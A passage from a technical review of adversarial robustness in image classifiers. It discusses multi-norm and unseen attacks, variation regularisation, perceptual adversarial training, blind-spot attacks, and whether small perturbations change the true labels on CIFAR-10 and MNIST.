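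Networks trained against a single norm remain much weaker when the attacker can choose the norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench and found that their accuracy under the worst norm was on average 23.5 points below their $\ell_\infty$ accuracy. The $\ell_\infty$-trained models were consistently weakest against $\ell_1$ attacks.

### Conflict between sizes of the same attack

Robustness to different budgets can also conflict within a single norm. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several $\ell_\infty$ budgets. The network trained at 1/255 classified 93.09% of clean images correctly, but only 20.50% under PGD at 8/255. The network trained at 8/255 classified 84.07% of clean images correctly and 43.10% under the same attack.

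Their remedy is a network that takes the attack size $\varepsilon$ as a second input. A small added module uses $\varepsilon$ to rescale and shift the features in each layer, so one network can behave like several specialists. They train it on attack sizes of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. Hou and Liu write that it matches or beats the best specialist at every size under all three of their attacks, but this does not hold in their AutoAttack results. The table shows accuracy at 8/255, with the specialist trained at that size.

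| Network | Test attack | Specialist (%) | Network that takes $\varepsilon$ as input (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 43.10 | 45.16 |
| ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 31.29 | 25.28 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | PGD | 45.09 | 46.63 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack | 37.51 | 24.47 |

Under AutoAttack at 8/255, even the specialists trained at 4/255 did better, scoring 26.78% and 31.49%, so the apparent success at 8/255 depends on a weak attack. The specialists are weak too, since Pang and colleagues got 48.39% from a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training.

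A defender also won't know the size of a real attack in advance. When Hou and Liu configured the ResNet-18 for no attack, its PGD accuracy at 8/255 fell to 11.68%. Always configuring it for 8/255 avoids that problem but lowers clean accuracy from 93.85% to 87.44%. That is still higher than the 84.07% of the specialist trained at 8/255, so some of the apparent conflict between attack sizes seems avoidable, at least under PGD.

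### Why success on trained attacks doesn't carry over to new ones

Training against a union of attacks doesn't constrain how a classifier behaves under attacks outside the union, including mixtures of the trained attacks. In the artificial problem with budgets of 0.15 and 3, one classifier withstood both attacks on roughly 65% of inputs. But an attacker who combines them, using two-thirds of the $\ell_\infty$ budget and a third of the $\ell_1$ budget, can shift every weak feature by 0.1 and move $x_0$ to zero. The features then carry no information about the class, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

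Tramèr and Boneh tested such mixtures on networks trained with the max strategy. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ noise with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, even though the networks had trained on both types of perturbation. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ with $\ell_1$ noise on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%, as expected if the networks are close to linear near each image.

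The same geometry explains why some tests on held-out attacks look encouraging. Maini and colleagues removed the $\ell_2$ attack from MSD training on MNIST, and accuracy under $\ell_2$ PGD fell by only 2%. But $\ell_2$ lies between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$, so the two remaining attacks already covered much of it. Hou and Liu's "unseen" budgets of 3, 5, 6 and 7/255 also lie between budgets the network trained on. Neither test measures robustness to a different kind of attack.

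Croce and Hein ran a harder test on CIFAR-10 with eight attacks that the networks had not been trained against, including patches, altered borders, fog, snow and elastic warping. The network trained with E-AT averaged 40.4% accuracy across them, compared with 34.9% for the best network trained against a single norm, so training against more norms helps with new attacks. But when the attacker could choose among the eight for each image, accuracy fell to 15.9% for the E-AT network and 8.6% for the best single-norm network.

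## The view that each attack is a new data distribution

An attack turns clean images into altered ones, so each attack produces its own distribution of inputs. A network trained on one of these distributions can do badly on another, just as a classifier trained on photographs and sketches often does badly on paintings. Researchers call each such source of data a domain, and learning from several domains to do well on a new one is domain generalisation. On this view, adversarial training fails against unseen attacks because it fails at domain generalisation. This can happen even when the labels are correct, because the inputs can change while their correct labels stay the same.

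Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, checked that attacks leave different traces. They trained a vision transformer to tell which of nine sources an altered CIFAR-10 image came from. It was right 45.1% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured how such shifts affect 706 robust models. Under six unseen attacks, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 models trained against $\ell_\infty$, 42 points for those trained against $\ell_2$, and 22 points for ImageNet models trained against $\ell_\infty$. Robustness also depends on the images. When the attack was the one used in training but the images changed, for example through added fog or a different collection of photographs, accuracy fell by 18, 20 and 27 points for the same three groups.

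### A bound on the cost of changing the attack

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, give this view a mathematical form. The defender trains against a source threat model $S$. The attacker uses a target threat model $T$, which contains everything in $S$ and more. Let $L_S$ and $L_T$ be the average loss on new images under the worst perturbation in each, and let $\hat L_S$ be the loss under $S$ on the training images. Then

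$$L_T - \hat L_S = (L_T - L_S) + (L_S - \hat L_S)$$

Robust overfitting increases $L_S - \hat L_S$, the gap between the loss on new images and the loss on training images. The bound concerns $L_T - L_S$, the increase in loss from changing the attack.

Dai and colleagues treat the network as a feature extractor $h$ followed by a classifier. For each image, they take the two permitted versions whose features are furthest apart. The average of that distance over all images is the variation of $h$:

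$$\mathcal{V}(h,N) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{u,\,v\,\in\,N(x)} \|h(u)-h(v)\|_2\Big]$$

where $N(x)$ is the set of permitted versions of $x$, and $u$ and $v$ are any two of them. The theorem then states that

$$L_T - L_S \;\le\; \rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal{V}(h,T)$$

Here $\sigma$ limits how fast the classifier's output changes with the features, and $\rho$ limits how fast the loss changes with the output. The bound holds because the worst image in $S$ and the worst image in $T$ both belong to $T$, so their features are at most the maximum distance apart, and their losses differ by at most $\rho\sigma$ times that distance.

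The defender doesn't know $T$ and so can't measure $\mathcal{V}(h,T)$. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function, which bounds the variation under $T$ using the variation under $S$. No such function exists in general for ordinary training, because $S$ contains only the clean image and the variation under $S$ is always zero. They prove that a linear expansion function exists for linear feature extractors and $\ell_p$ attacks, under a condition on the extractor.

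The factor can be large, though. Suppose $S$ allows $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255 and $T$ also allows $\ell_2$ changes of up to 0.5. If an extractor outputs the value of a single pixel, that output can change by at most 0.031 in either direction under $S$ but by up to 0.5 under $T$, so its variation grows sixteenfold.

### Whether the bound predicts anything

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and may be a poor predictor of the loss under an unseen attack. For example, if the features are the network's raw outputs, then $\sigma = 1$, and for cross-entropy $\rho = \sqrt2$. If the target attack can move the outputs by an average distance of 2, the bound allows the loss to rise by up to 2.8. Guessing evenly among ten classes has a loss of 2.3, so a network's loss could rise from zero to more than that of guessing without violating the bound.

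The researchers also measured the variation of 315 ResNet-18 checkpoints for each source threat model. In every case, a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. This suggests that reducing variation under the training attack also limits it under the other attack, but the test covered only $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. They had to run the target attack to draw the line, so a defender can't use this method for an attack that doesn't exist yet.

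*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* drops the assumption that $T$ contains $S$. Its bound adds up how far each attack can move the outputs from those for the clean image, so it covers any pair of attacks. However, it requires a bounded, continuous loss. Cross-entropy is unbounded, and the error rate jumps whenever the predicted class changes. The bound is therefore better read as a reason to keep the outputs stable than as a forecast of robust accuracy.

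### Training with a variation penalty

Variation regularisation adds the variation under the source attack to the usual objective:

$$\min_f \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\ell(f(x'),y_i) + \lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Big]$$

To compute the penalty, PGD starts with two copies of the image and perturbs both within the budget to make their features as different as possible. In the main experiments, $h$ is the whole network, so the penalty applies to its raw outputs. The penalty doesn't use a label, although the first term still uses the copied label.

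The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The training budgets were 0.5 in $\ell_2$ and 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$. In the last four columns, an image counts as correct only if the model also classifies it correctly under the training attack. The last column adds a recolouring attack to the three before it.

| Training attack | $\lambda$ | Clean (%) | Training attack (%) | $\ell_\infty$, 12/255 (%) | $\ell_2$, 1 (%) | StAdv (%) | All (%) |
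|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | 0 | 88.49 | 66.65 | 6.44 | 34.72 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| $\ell_2$ | 1 | 85.21 | 67.38 | 13.43 | 40.74 | 34.40 | 11.77 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0 | 82.83 | 47.47 | 28.09 | 24.94 | 4.38 | 2.48 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.5 | 72.91 | 48.84 | 33.69 | 24.38 | 18.62 | 12.59 |

The largest gains are against the pixel-shifting attack StAdv, which is very different from either training attack. For the $\ell_\infty$ model, the penalty didn't help against $\ell_2$ attacks and lowered clean accuracy by almost 10 points. A larger network, WRN-28-10, lost 13 points of clean accuracy, while its accuracy against all the attacks together rose from 1.10% to 14.72%. Most of the robustness to the training attack still doesn't carry over to other attacks.

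The loss of clean accuracy isn't surprising. A network that gives the same output for every image has zero variation and no gap between attacks, so the penalty pushes training towards networks that respond less to their input. If the true label distribution changes within the budget, a network with zero variation can't match that change. Pang and colleagues criticised this over-smoothing.

The later study penalised the distance between the outputs for the clean and attacked images, which is always between half the variation and the full variation. Replacing the attack with random noise during initial training also improved robustness to unseen attacks. Noise contains no information about any particular attack, so part of the benefit seems to come from smoother outputs in general.

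### Perceptual adversarial training

Another approach is to make the training threat model so broad that it already includes later attacks. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, train against every perturbation within a certain LPIPS distance of the image. To compute this distance, they run both images through a convolutional network and record the activations in each layer. They scale the activations at each position to length 1 and divide each layer by the square root of its number of positions. If $\phi(x)$ is the resulting list of numbers, the distance is

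$$d(x_1,x_2) = \|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is adversarial training with the constraint $d(x,x')\le\varepsilon$ in place of an $\ell_p$ budget. The distance can come from the network being trained ("self") or from a separate, fixed AlexNet. In a study with human participants, the AlexNet distance had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed an attack.

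LPIPS distance puts different attacks on a common scale. Equally noticeable recolourings and pixel shifts have very different $\ell_2$ sizes but similar LPIPS sizes, so a moderate LPIPS budget can include both.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 1 in $\ell_2$. The union column covers the four attacks to its left. LPA, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, is the strongest attack Laidlaw and colleagues found within an LPIPS budget.

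| Training | Clean (%) | $\ell_\infty$ (%) | $\ell_2$ (%) | StAdv (%) | Recolouring (%) | Union (%) | LPA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| $\ell_2$ | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| All four, max strategy | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| PAT, self | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
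| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

Without training on any of the four attacks, PAT did at least as well against their union as a network trained on all of them. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, its union accuracy was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for $\ell_2$ training. These are some of the best results for unseen attacks in this literature.

The reported gain in average accuracy on unseen attacks, from about 25% to 49% on CIFAR-10, is less reliable. The averages for networks trained on a single norm include LPA, where those networks score close to zero, but PAT's averages exclude it. On the three attacks that neither $\ell_2$ training nor PAT used, $\ell_2$ training averages 33.6% and PAT with AlexNet averages 53.6%. This gain is still large, but it comes mainly from StAdv, and PAT is about 11 points worse than $\ell_2$ training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

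It's also debatable to what extent these attacks are unseen. Laidlaw and colleagues found that LPA could fool a network on nearly every image that $\ell_2$ or StAdv attacks could. The training set of perturbations therefore largely covered the test attacks, and Dai and colleagues would call an attack inside that set foreseen. PAT shows that a well-chosen set of training perturbations can cover many attacks, but it doesn't show that robustness extends beyond that set. Laidlaw and colleagues place visible patches outside it.

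A broad threat model is also hard to defend against. LPA reduced even the best network's accuracy to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on the ImageNet subset. Dai and colleagues raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 30.8% by adding the variation penalty to PAT, without losing clean accuracy, but accuracy against the union of the four other attacks rose only from 27.8% to 28.8%. With half the training budget, the penalty raised union accuracy much more, from 2.1% to 24.9%, mostly by improving robustness to StAdv.

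### Looking for what attacks have in common

If several attacks leave the same evidence of a cat intact, a network could learn to use only that evidence. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features*, build a network that cleans images before they reach the classifier. An encoder turns the attacked image into features, and a decoder rebuilds the clean image from them. The training aligns the distributions of features across attacks in two ways. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to predict from the features which attack was used, while the encoder is trained to make the discriminator give every attack equal probability. A further loss term pulls the features for every attack towards the same normal distribution.

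Zhou and colleagues trained the cleaner on two versions of $\ell_\infty$ PGD, one aiming for a particular wrong class and one for any wrong class. On CIFAR-10, its error against StAdv was 36.81%, compared with 44.86% for standard adversarial training. Without the normal-distribution term, its error against StAdv was much higher. But features common to two versions of PGD may not be common to all attacks. Adding StAdv to the training attacks on MNIST cut the error under a different spatial attack from 25.79% to 16.32%. Zhou and colleagues also rely on broad coverage, since they recommend choosing training attacks that roughly cover the ones expected later.

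Ibrahim and colleagues align the losses instead of the features. They use a method from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), which adds the variance of the loss across domains to the average loss:

$$L_{\text{REx}} = L_{\text{avg}} + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}_D(L_D)$$

Suppose one network has losses of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.6 under three attacks, and another has a loss of 1.1 under all three. The first network has a lower average loss, 1.0, but its variance is 0.19, so with $\beta=1$ the method prefers the second. The hope is that a network that isn't especially weak against any known attack will also be weak against fewer new ones.

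On CIFAR-10, risk extrapolation raised accuracy against the full set of attacks to 23.5%, from 16.9% for the best baseline. That gain is weak evidence about unseen attacks, because the network had trained on a Carlini–Wagner attack that was the baseline's main weakness. On the attacks that no network had trained on, it scored 27.9%, slightly below the 28.9% of plain $\ell_\infty$ training. Several of those attacks also differ from the training attacks only in search method or strength. The results on new types of attack are more encouraging, with 31.8% against StAdv and 63.5% against recolouring, compared with 12.1% and 50.5% for $\ell_\infty$ training.

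It would be somewhat surprising if domain generalisation methods worked for new attacks, given their record elsewhere. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) cites evidence that no existing method significantly beats well-tuned training on the pooled data. Tramèr and Boneh's "average" strategy is this kind of pooled training, with attacks as the domains.

*CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong et al., 2021) gives a causal version of the argument. It divides the causes of an image into content, which determines the label, and style, which doesn't. Content and style are independent at first but become linked once we see the image. If a brown patch could come from a dog or from warm lighting, learning that the light was warm makes a dog less likely. A network can use such links to predict labels on clean images, much as it can use non-robust features. An attack changes the link between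 style and label without changing the content.

CausalAdv is designed to make that link the same on clean and attacked images. It adds a second classifier, which predicts the label from the part of the network's internal representation that the main classifier doesn't use. Without the extra terms, the objective is standard adversarial training. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 51.92% to 54.44% at the best checkpoint, and clean accuracy fell from 83.56% to 80.42%. The drop between the best and last checkpoints shrank from 5.5 points to 2.6, so the method reduced robust overfitting while keeping the copied labels. But all the tests used $\ell_\infty$ attacks at the perturbation size used in training, so they don't show whether the method helps against unseen attacks.

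### An attacker who responds to the finished model

In ordinary domain generalisation, the test images don't depend on the classifier's weights. A hospital scanner, for example, produces the same images whichever network classifies them. An attacker alters images based on the model's weights, so every change to the model also changes the test distribution. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the training distribution also changes in every epoch, which violates an assumption behind most domain generalisation methods.

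In the main tests by Zhou and colleagues, the attacker fooled the classifier without taking the cleaning network into account. Under targeted PGD on MNIST, the error was 1.29%, but it rose to 58.52% when the attacker used the gradients of the cleaner and classifier together. On CIFAR-10, an attack that approximated the cleaner's gradient raised the PGD error from 38.66% to 60.47%. Standard adversarial training, without a cleaner, had an error of 51.02% under PGD. A new attack could still change the features that were common to the attacks in the training set.

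The bound of Dai and colleagues avoids this problem because it covers the worst input in a set, and an attacker who adapts can't do more damage than that input does. But someone has to specify the set. Aligning distributions doesn't require this, but it gives no guarantee once the attacker responds.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries* proposes updating the defence as attacks appear. The defender tolerates a higher loss for a limited time after a new attack becomes known, then must restore robustness to every known attack. Fine-tuning on the new attack alone damages robustness to the old ones. Penalising changes in the outputs during both training and fine-tuning raised accuracy against the union of $\ell_2$, StAdv and recolouring attacks by 5.48 points. The penalty makes recovery easier, but the model stays exposed to a new attack until someone discovers it.

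### Blind spots near the training data

An attacker can also choose which clean image to start from. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) first measured how far each ordinary test image was from its five nearest training images, using a network's internal features. Attacks succeeded more often on images that were further away.

They then changed the contrast and brightness of MNIST digits by multiplying every pixel value by $\alpha$ and adding $\beta$, with black at −0.5 and white at 0.5. The digits remained easy to read, and an adversarially trained network still classified at least 98% of them correctly. But the success rate of attacks within its training budget of 0.3 rose sharply, from 9.7% to 93.65% with $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.05$. Since lower contrast makes a given perturbation relatively larger, Zhang and colleagues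 also tried shrinking the budget by a factor of $\alpha$. The success rate was still 82.5%.

They conclude that the altered digits fall in regions that the training data cover poorly. Their measurements count against this, because the altered digits were hardly any further from the training images than the originals were. A more specific explanation fits the figures better. Tramèr and Boneh found that MNIST networks trained at this budget learn to ignore pixel values below about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker can raise the black background of an ordinary digit only to 0.3, but can push a slightly grey background past the cut-off. The table gives brightness on the 0–1 scale, with rows ordered by the highest value the background can reach.

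| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Background | Attack budget | Highest background | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.70 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.20 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.30 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 75.20 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 95.45 |
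| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95 |

The success rate rises with the highest background value in every row, even where the budget falls, and the five other MNIST results fit the same order. So the network's robustness seems to have depended on a cut-off that worked only because the training digits had black backgrounds. This supports the claim that robustness is fitted to the training distribution, but it doesn't show that distance from the training data is what matters.

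Photographs have no uniform black background, so the same cut-off can't explain failures on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about half of its test images are already in blind spots, but they infer this partly from how easily attacks succeed on those images. The benchmark by Li and colleagues gives more direct evidence. For CIFAR-10 models trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, changing the contrast of the test images lowered robust accuracy by an average of 32 points, even though the attack and budget were the same as in training.

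## Do permitted perturbations change the true label?

Dong and colleagues' explanation of robust overfitting requires some perturbations to make the original class less likely to be correct. The explanation based on non-robust features assumes that a perturbed image of a cat usually still shows a cat, and that only the network's prediction is wrong. Each explanation could hold for different images and perturbation budgets, so it matters how often a permitted perturbation changes the true label.

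A majority vote among people labeling perturbed images detects only label flips. Suppose ten people all call a clean picture a cat and nine still do after the perturbation. The majority label is unchanged, but the share for "cat" has fallen from 1 to 0.9, which is the size of the mismatch in Dong and colleagues' ten-class example. A study that uses majority votes could therefore find no changed labels in a dataset with exactly the noise that their theory describes.

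### Edits that people notice and models ignore

An invariance-based adversarial example changes the true label while the model's answer stays the same, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Rounding removes most small perturbations, so the classifier is very robust in $\ell_\infty$. But rounding also erases a visible stroke drawn in a grey of 0.45 on a black background, so two digits that look quite different to a person can become identical inputs to the rest of the classifier.

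Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, built on this work and searched for such edits on MNIST without using the model under test. Their method starts from a digit, say an 8, and takes training images of other digits. It rotates these images by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to six pixels, and shears and resizes them, none of which should change the digit they show. It then picks the transformed image closest to the 8, perhaps a 3.

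For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the method moves each pixel of the 8 as far towards its value in the 3 as the budget allows. When only a few pixels may change, it groups the pixels that differ between the two images into clusters, tries every combination of clusters, and uses a generative model to pick the result that looks most like a real digit. Successful edits of this kind changed an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

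Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An edit counted as a success if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a label other than the original. The raters were reliable on unaltered digits, since all of them agreed on 98 of 100 and over 90% agreed on the other two. The last two columns below show how often two networks matched the raters on automated edits that changed the raters' most common answer. The trained network had standard adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3.

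| Edit | New label for people (%) | Undefended network agrees (%) | Trained network agrees (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, automated | 55 | 80 | 56 |
| $\ell_\infty$ 0.3, automated | 21 | 33 | 0 |
| $\ell_\infty$ 0.3, by hand | 26 | – | – |
| $\ell_\infty$ 0.4, automated | 37 | 51 | 16 |
| $\ell_\infty$ 0.4, by hand | 88 | – | – |

The percentages for the networks at 0.3 come from only about 20 digits. But every robust model in the comparison agreed with people less often than the undefended network did, on all three kinds of automated edit.

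One network had been proved to keep its correct answer on 87% of MNIST test images under any $\ell_\infty$ change of up to 0.4. On the automated edits at 0.4, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only about 60% (63% in the paper's detailed results). On the handmade edits, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof is correct, but it only shows that the network keeps the original label, which is no longer right for many of the edited images. The MNIST tests of rejection at a budget of 0.4 have the same problem, because they also treat the original label as correct for every permitted image.

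These votes also give a rough minimum for the label mismatch. If everyone agreed on the clean digit and at least 70% now choose a different one, the total variation distance for that digit is at least 0.7. With 21% of digits changed, the average worst-case mismatch at 0.3 is at least 0.21 × 0.7 ≈ 0.15. The handmade edits at 0.4 imply an average of at least 0.62. This average is the constant $C$ in Pang and colleagues' bounds, so $C$ is far from zero on MNIST at these budgets.

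However, these edits were designed to change the label. The perturbations in adversarial training are chosen only to raise the network's loss, and they may change what people see much less often. A budget of 0.3 is also about ten times the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10 and perturbations of 32/255 could gradually turn one class into another, which are three to four times the usual budget.

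### The trade-off, and why a better distance is hard to find

In one of their examples, Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple. The $\ell_2$ size of the change was 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A model that withstands every change of size 19 must call the pineapple a goldfinch, while a model that withstands only smaller changes can still fail on noise that nobody would notice. (The largest $\ell_2$ attack in Kang and colleagues' tests, 4,800 on the 0–255 scale, has a size of 18.8 on this one.)

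If the chosen distance doesn't match human categories, changing the training budget only exchanges one kind of error for another. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that turns $x$ into an image of another class, and suppose some images further than $\varepsilon^*(x)$ from $x$ still belong to the original class. A model trained with a budget below $\varepsilon^*(x)$ may be wrong on those distant images, while robustness at a budget above $\varepsilon^*(x)$ forces the model to be wrong on the nearby image of another class.

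This would not happen with a distance that matched human categories, placing every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. With the distance, anyone could classify every image correctly by keeping one labelled example per class and choosing the nearest. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could define the distance as 0 between images of the same class and 1 otherwise. Learned distances such as LPIPS, used in perceptual training, can reduce the mismatch, but removing it would require solving the classification task.

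The proof requires a match at every distance. A defender who only wants labels to stay correct within a small ball needs much less, and a budget below the smallest $\varepsilon^*(x)$ in the dataset would be enough. The argument shows that such a budget leaves other errors unaddressed, but it doesn't show that 8/255 is too large for CIFAR-10.

On MNIST, networks also become insensitive to changes larger than the training budget without becoming robust to them. A network trained at 0.2 had 6% robust accuracy at 0.3 and 0% at 0.4, yet it agreed with people less often than an undefended network did on the edits of 0.3 and above. Training had made it ignore some changes that matter to people, but an attacker could still fool it with changes that don't matter to them.

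Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this, because the altered digits never occur in the dataset. MNIST digits are centred and tidy, which makes some accidental patterns reliable. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 and survives perturbations of 0.4, although it is weak evidence that a digit is an 8 in general. Tramèr and colleagues call such patterns overly robust features. Rotating and shifting the training digits makes some of these patterns less reliable. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often, but they still did worse than an undefended network when large perturbations were allowed.

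### A ceiling near 90% on CIFAR-10

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* provides two kinds of evidence on whether perturbations within the usual budget of 8/255 change a photograph's true label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked why the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 71%, when clean accuracy was near 100%.

They began by adversarially training networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They then fitted a formula to the loss. For generated images of perfect quality it is

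$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but the last never does. A separate fit converts loss into accuracy under a 40-step attack, as roughly $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$. At a loss of 0.48, that is 90%.

The formula makes good predictions for practical training runs. Bartoldson and colleagues used it to choose the settings for a network with 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million images. With their correction for the quality of the generated images, the formula predicts a loss of about 0.69 and an accuracy of about 74%. The network reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, a record at the time.

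The plateau itself is less certain, because it depends on the shape of the formula far outside the fitted range. A second formula that fits the data about equally well has a floor of 0.52, which converts to a plateau of 87%. For one of the better image generators they actually used, the floor is 0.56 and the plateau is about 84%. Wrong labels would produce a floor, but so would a limit of the architecture or the training method. They estimate that reaching 90% would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs of the time.

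Progress since then has been slow. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reached 74.97% under AutoAttack with a large vision transformer in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. The network that Bunzel ranks first scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but less under a stronger attack. It is a trained network of the same design as the one that scored 73.71%, with the filtering step from *MeanSparse* (2024) added.

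Higher figures exist, such as 76.11% for the noise-based defence in *DIGN* (2026). But an $\ell_2$ attack lowered one DIGN network's accuracy only from 82.09% to 82.07%, which suggests that the attack failed to find good perturbations. The best well-tested results are therefore still around 74% or 75%, about 15 points below the predicted plateau.

### What people see in the attacked photographs

To test whether wrong labels explain the plateau, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which their best network failed under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three people later classified the clean versions too.

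An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 10,000 test images (7.3%) were invalid. In 39% of those, or about 280 images, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong label. The rest had become too unclear to recognise. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, so most of its errors were on valid images.

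The estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label comes from the raters' average accuracy. If people correctly classify the 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy over the whole test set is 90.46%. That is close to the plateau in the scaling law, and Bartoldson and colleagues argue that the two results support each other.

But the attack caused only roughly 6 of the missing 9.5 points. The 90.46% implies that the three people were right on about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images. Their accuracy there was 25% lower than on the clean versions, so they must also have misclassified more than a tenth of the clean ones, which accounts for the rest of the missing points. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and these were probably among the harder ones.

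That fall in individual votes is more relevant to Dong and colleagues' theory than the count of invalid images. The average share of votes for the original class fell by 0.2 to 0.25 on the 2,629 images. The total variation distance can't be smaller than this fall, so the average mismatch over the whole test set is at least about 0.06, even if the other images didn't change. Clear cases in which most people saw the same wrong class as the network made up less than 3% of the test set. The mismatch in this sample was therefore at least twice the share of outright flips, and not far below the 0.1 in Dong and colleagues' example.

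This is a small study, and its result could be too high or too low. All three people worked on the project and knew the ten classes well. They may also have misclassified some of the 7,371 images that the calculation assumes they got right. AutoAttack searches for images that fool the network, so a search aimed at people, like the one on MNIST, might find changed labels for many more photographs within the same budget.

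### Attacks on robust models mislead people more

Whether a perturbation fools people also depends on which network was attacked. Bartoldson and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which adversarial examples made against ordinary networks fooled people only when they had little time to look. Gaziv and colleagues found that small $\ell_2$ perturbations of ImageNet photographs fooled people more easily if the attacked network had been adversarially trained.

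This is plausibly because a robust network relies less on patterns that people don't notice. To make it label a horse as a dog, an attacker has to weaken the features of a horse or add those of a dog, and people use these features too.

If so, the label mismatch should grow during adversarial training, because each attack targets the current network. Bartoldson and colleagues show one example, an image of a horse that looked like something between a horse and a dog after an ordinary ten-step training attack. They didn't count how often this happens in training.

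The figure of 0.06 is therefore hard to apply to the original experiments on robust overfitting. It comes from a much more robust network than the ones Dong and colleagues trained, and perturbations made against theirs probably change people's answers less. But their frozen training set used twice the usual perturbation budget, and larger perturbations probably change people's answers more.

### Bounds from Bayes error

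Human votes are expensive, so some researchers have tried to do without them. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) starts from the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier. This error is above zero whenever the same image could belong to more than one class, as with a blurry photo of an animal that might be a cat or a dog.

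Requiring robustness adds to this error. Suppose images are points spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1, with dogs to the left of zero and cats to the right. A classifier with its boundary at zero makes no mistakes on clean inputs. If an attacker can move each point by up to 0.1 and the original label still counts as correct, the attacker can cause a mistake on any point within 0.1 of the boundary. These points make up 10% of the data, and moving the boundary doesn't lower the error.

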